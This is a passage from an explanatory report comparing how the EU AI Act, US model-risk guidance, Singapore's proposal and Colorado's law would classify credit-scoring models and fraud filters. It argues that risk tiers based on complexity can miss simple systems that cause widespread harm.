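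These rules apply from 2 December 2027. An amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a page its research service updated that month.

A company that builds a scoring system, or substantially changes one, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document it and assess whether it meets the rules. A lender that only uses the system must monitor it and have people oversee it. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also reports that since July 2026 companies may process sensitive personal data if they strictly need it to find and correct bias.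 A European lender can therefore use such data to test whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group, under conditions such as restricting access to the data and deleting it afterwards.

The Act exempts systems in use before a cut-off date from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. This could give a lender a reason to leave an old model unchanged, although *PDx* found that every type of credit model became less accurate without updates.

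### Prices, fraud and complaints

The draft guidelines do not classify AI systems used only for pricing as high-risk, even if they rely on the results of a credit assessment. If a lender uses one system to estimate each applicant's risk and set the interest rate, the high-risk duties cover the whole system. If it sends the risk score to a separate pricing system, the duties cover only the scoring system, although borrowers could pay the same rates either way.

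The exclusion covers pricing, where Bartlett and colleagues suspected that mortgage lenders charged more to people who were less likely to shop around. A regulator could try to cover pricing through another passage of the draft, which treats linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The European Commission doesn't explain how that passage fits with the exclusion. For life and health insurance, by contrast, the Act lists pricing itself as a high-risk use.

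The Act contains an exception for detecting financial fraud. Under the draft, fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, and the system stays outside the credit category even if a lender uses its output in a credit assessment. If such a tool wrongly flags an applicant's payslip as forged and the lender refuses her, none of the high-risk duties apply to the tool. All of them would apply to a credit model if the lender refused her because the model predicted a 21% risk.

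Payment fraud systems such as Ant International's transformer fall outside the credit category even without the fraud exception, since they don't estimate anyone's ability to repay. Under the EU AI Act, that transformer, with its billions of weights, would face lighter duties than a small tree ensemble used for car loans. The fraud exception depends on neither a model's complexity nor the severity of its mistakes. It covers both a tool that stops a £5 card payment and one that locks an account holding someone's wages.

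Systems that handle complaints about loan decisions also fall outside the credit category, as long as they don't reassess creditworthiness. A lender could use AI to sort appeals and leave the strongest ones until last, and the system would still fall outside that category.

These interpretations are not law and may change. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), but did not appear to have done so by early December.

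### Would the public benefits category catch a freezing filter?

Another entry on the high-risk list covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, such as unemployment benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This entry has no exception for fraud detection. One of the draft's examples is a system that looks for signs of fraud in benefit applications and passes suspicious ones to a case handler. The European Commission considers this system high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend someone's benefits.

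That example resembles Bank of America's filter, which froze the benefit cards of people who reported thefts. Suppose a European bank paid unemployment benefits for a government and used the same filter. If people wrote the filter's three conditions, it would not count as an AI system, because the Act's introductory text says the term should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The benefits category would therefore not apply, however many cards the filter froze.

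If the bank instead trained a model on past theft reports, the model would be an AI system and would be harder to classify. The draft extends the category to private firms to which an authority outsources its activities, and paying out benefits could be such an activity. But the state would already have decided that the cardholder was eligible, and the bank would use the model only to judge whether her theft report was genuine. A freeze does not legally revoke her benefit, though it stops her from spending it. A court could reasonably decide either way.

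Replacing a crude list of conditions with a more accurate model might bring the bank under strict duties it would have avoided by keeping the list. For accounts that held wages, neither the list nor the model would be high-risk.

### Is a scorecard an AI system?

The same first test could remove much of Europe's credit scoring from the tier. The dispute is over paragraph 42 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established "optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". According to the paragraph, these models do not go beyond "basic data processing", and many years of use can be a sign of this.

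Banks read the paragraph as excluding logistic regression. In the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), the country's banking and insurance industries argue that a regression model used on its own is not AI, because people specify its structure, its weights are visible and its results are reproducible. They wrote because they were worried by signs that the Commission's AI Office might widen its interpretation.

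The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, reads the same paragraph much more narrowly. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the paragraph excludes regression only where the purpose is to make an optimisation run better. A scorecard that decides about people would therefore still count as an AI system, unlike a program that speeds up weather simulations. ICCL also argues that how long a method has been in use should not affect whether it counts as AI.

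Most of the surrounding text supports ICCL. The guidelines describe supervised learning, one of the main AI techniques, as learning a mapping from labelled examples to outputs. A lender does this when it fits a scorecard to past borrowers labelled as having repaid or defaulted. The guidelines define basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, including development, and fitting a scorecard's weights is a form of learning.

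They also exclude "simple prediction systems", but their examples are programs that predict an average, such as last week's mean temperature. The credit equivalent would be a model that predicted the same default rate for every applicant. Unlike logistic regression, such a model could not tell a safe borrower from a risky one.

The industry's strongest evidence that traditional models fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system is that the Commission named logistic regression in a paragraph about exclusions. Its other arguments are weaker. The Act says only that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so a fixed model can qualify, although EBF's *Understanding Credit Scoring*, an earlier joint statement by European finance associations, stressed that traditional models do not keep learning after lenders put them into use. The definition also doesn't mention transparency, and a model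 that people can read can still make inferences.

The German committee accepts that regression can be part of an AI system when other components shape its decisions, for example by generating its inputs automatically. This would include hybrids like the one Kanziga and colleagues built from a scorecard and boosted trees. But the committee also treats a method that changes the weights of variables based on data as a sign of AI. It presumably means changes while the model is in use, but ordinary fitting also sets the weights from data.

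The committee also places classical expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, outside the definition, whereas the European Commission treats early medical expert systems as AI because they draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. Under the Commission's reading, a three-condition filter is still almost certainly outside the definition, since it only checks whether a report matches a list, but a bank whose software reasons from thousands of interlocking fraud rules could not be as sure that its system is outside.

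None of these documents binds a court, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the question. If the industry is right, a German bureau could calculate millions of scores by logistic regression with none of the Act's high-risk duties, while a small lender using boosted trees would have all of them. The ECB's proposal to take logistic regression out of the high-risk tier for credit scoring would have much the same effect. People scored this way would keep their GDPR rights, which don't depend on the type of model, as the SCHUFA ruling showed.

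### The American guidance on model risk

US bank regulators use complexity more openly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April and known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. It defines a tool as a model only if it is "complex" and uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex".

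The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. An error in adding up legal fees, like the one that led some Wells Fargo borrowers to lose their homes, could fall under the arithmetic exclusion. The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for the excluded tools.

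For a system that counts as a model, the guidance separates several influences on risk:

- Inherent risk comes from the model itself, and rises with its complexity, the number of assumptions it needs and problems with its data.
- Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model, which the bank can measure by the size of the portfolio.
- Purpose is what the model is for, and regulatory or financial risk uses count as more serious.

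Exposure and purpose together make up "materiality", and the most material models need the most thorough checks. A scorecard used for £10 billion of mortgages could need more scrutiny than a neural network used in a small pilot. The agencies also warn that a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies or misuses it. Such misuse explains some of the failures in the enforcement cases better than inherent risk does.

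But the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are problems for the bank, such as losses and errors in its accounts. If a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 customers for two weeks and each holds $900, the bank still owes them $900,000 afterward. Its financial loss might be close to zero unless customers sue or a regulator intervenes, even if some customers missed their rent.

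The guidance is also optional and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. Five days after the guidance appeared, the CFPB published the rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B, which further weakened the federal reasons to examine a lending model closely.

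### Singapore and Colorado

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would have financial firms rate their AI by complexity as well as impact and reliance. Impact is how much harm the system could do to the firm, its customers and others. Reliance is how far the firm depends on the system's output, including how much the system does without human involvement.

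A system's tier can depend on how a firm combines its ratings. Suppose a bank rates impact, complexity and reliance from 1 to 3. A freezing filter that no employee reviews gets 3, 1 and 3, a total of 7. A bureau score that a loan officer uses alongside other information gets 3, 1 and 2, a total of 6. A tree ensemble that refuses applicants automatically gets 3 on all three, a total of 9. If the top tier starts at 8, only the tree ensemble is in it. If the bank instead puts any system with a 3 for both impact and reliance in the top tier, the filter is in it too.

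However, the proposal is about AI, so a bank might exclude a hand-written filter without rating it. The impact and reliance ratings would then help customers with frozen accounts no more than the EU's benefits category does.

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in 2024, applies a different use test. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it makes a "consequential decision" about a consumer or is a substantial factor in one. These decisions include whether someone gets a financial or lending service and at what cost or on what terms, so the bill would cover a separate pricing system, which the EU draft does not.

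Colorado's bill also exempts anti-fraud technology that does not use facial recognition, unless it makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision. A tool that only sends alerts to investigators could remain exempt, but one that closes accounts by itself probably could not. Unlike the EU exception, which depends on what the provider built the system for, Colorado's depends on what happens to the consumer.

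Colorado's 2024 law applies only to AI systems, and its definition of an AI system relies on inference, so a fixed list of conditions would probably fall outside it. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and lawmakers continued to debate a replacement. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to how a legislature can draw a risk tier than to what Colorado lenders must do now.

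### Three systems under four schemes

The table applies each scheme to three systems. The filter freezes an account when a theft report meets any of three conditions that people wrote. Lenders rely heavily on the bureau score, which comes from a logistic regression. The tree ensemble approves or refuses loan applicants.

| Scheme | Three-indicator filter | Logistic bureau score | Tree-ensemble underwriting |
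|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | Not an AI system, so never high-risk | High-risk if logistic regression is AI, which is disputed | High-risk |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Not a model if no statistical theory supports it | Probably a model, with low complexity and high exposure | A model with higher inherent risk |
| Singapore's 2025 proposal | Probably not rated; if rated, high impact and reliance but low complexity | High impact, low complexity, reliance depends on the lender | High on all three if decisions are automatic |
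| Colorado's 2024 text | Probably not an AI system | High-risk if it infers and is a substantial factor in the decision | High-risk |

Some of these entries are judgements, because no regulator has ruled on the three systems. The US guidance doesn't define "complex", so a bank could argue that a short scorecard isn't complex enough to be a model. That argument would be hard to defend, since logistic regression applies statistical theory and the guidance clearly calls for banks to check scores they buy from vendors.

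All four schemes treat the tree ensemble most strictly and the filter least strictly. This ranking matches how hard each system is to understand, but not what is known about harm, since a filter of this kind froze the benefits of tens of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. One case can't show that filters are generally worse than tree ensembles, and the same filter might have harmed almost nobody if a bank had used it only to pick reports for staff to examine. But none of the schemes would have prompted the bank to consider how the filter was used, because each would probably have excluded the filter before that question came up.

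Other laws can apply where a risk tier does not, as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act did in the Bank of America case, but the CFPB enforced that law only after the harm had happened. A risk tier could have required the bank to test its fraud filter before using it.

Lenders could use the same gap. Earnest's citizenship rule was a fixed condition applied before any model ran. Under the EU definition, such a rule would not be an AI system on its own, so a lender could move a troublesome criterion out of its high-risk model and into a rule that runs first. To catch this, a regulator would have to treat the rule and the model as a single system.

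### Should complexity count?

The best reason to count complexity when setting a risk tier is that faults in a complex model are harder to find. A scorecard with 30 yes-or-no facts has 30 weights, and a reviewer can check in an afternoon whether each one moves the score in a sensible direction. A tree ensemble can treat each of the more than one billion combinations of those facts differently. Nobody can inspect them all, so the reviewer has to test the model on a sample of cases.

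Testing a model on a sample of loans can miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose an ensemble gives a 25% risk to an unusual group, one applicant in 500, whose true risk is 5%. A test on 5,000 past loans would include about ten of them. Two or three would have defaulted if the model were right, and probably none or one if it were wrong. Ten people are too few to distinguish these cases with confidence, yet for every million applicants the lender would refuse 1,900 people who would have repaid. Cheon and colleagues found a real oddity of this sort, in which XGBoost would have approved an applicant only if her income fell.

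The European Commission's *AI Act* page, an overview of the law, similarly justifies the rules on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. Supervisors can also check a model's complexity before anyone uses it, for example by seeing that it has 1,414 trees, whereas its harm appears only later. The German banks add that their scorecards already go through independent validation, regular testing and audit, and that regulating them again would draw supervisors away from riskier systems.

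But the difficulty of finding a fault is only one part of the risk. The expected harm also depends on how many people the fault affects and how badly:

expected harm = chance of an undetected fault × people affected × harm to each

In an invented example, a complex model has a 20% chance of an undetected fault that would refuse 1,000 people a store card, at a cost of £50 each, so its expected harm is £10,000. A simple filter has only a 5% chance of an undetected fault, but the fault would freeze 100,000 accounts at a cost of £500 each, so its expected harm is £2.5 million. If the two systems swapped uses, the complex model would have the greater expected harm. When two systems have the same use, the one with four times the chance of an undetected fault has four times the expected harm. Complexity is therefore a sound reason to ask for more testing within a use, but regulators still need to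 consider the use itself.

Simple models have hidden faults as well. A scorecard that gives everyone with a thin credit file the same penalty can have weights that all look sensible and still misjudge the half of that group who are low risk. A reviewer can't find this fault by reading the formula. As with the ensemble, the reviewer needs data on those people's outcomes.

The banks' point about existing checks is fair for large German lenders, which supervisors examine closely. It is less reassuring about companies like Earnest, which allegedly never tested its scorecard for disparate impact. It also weakens the complaint about cost, because a bank that already documents and validates its scorecard would have little new work to do, and the documents for a model with 20 weights are short.

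An exemption for simple techniques could also change which model a lender chooses. A lender that kept a scorecard to avoid the AI Act's duties would have less paperwork but might wrongly refuse more applicants, such as the extra 48 per 1,000 in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues. On a small or low-risk portfolio, where a scorecard predicts about as well as a more complex model, the exemption would do applicants little harm and might steer lenders towards the readable models that Rudin recommends.
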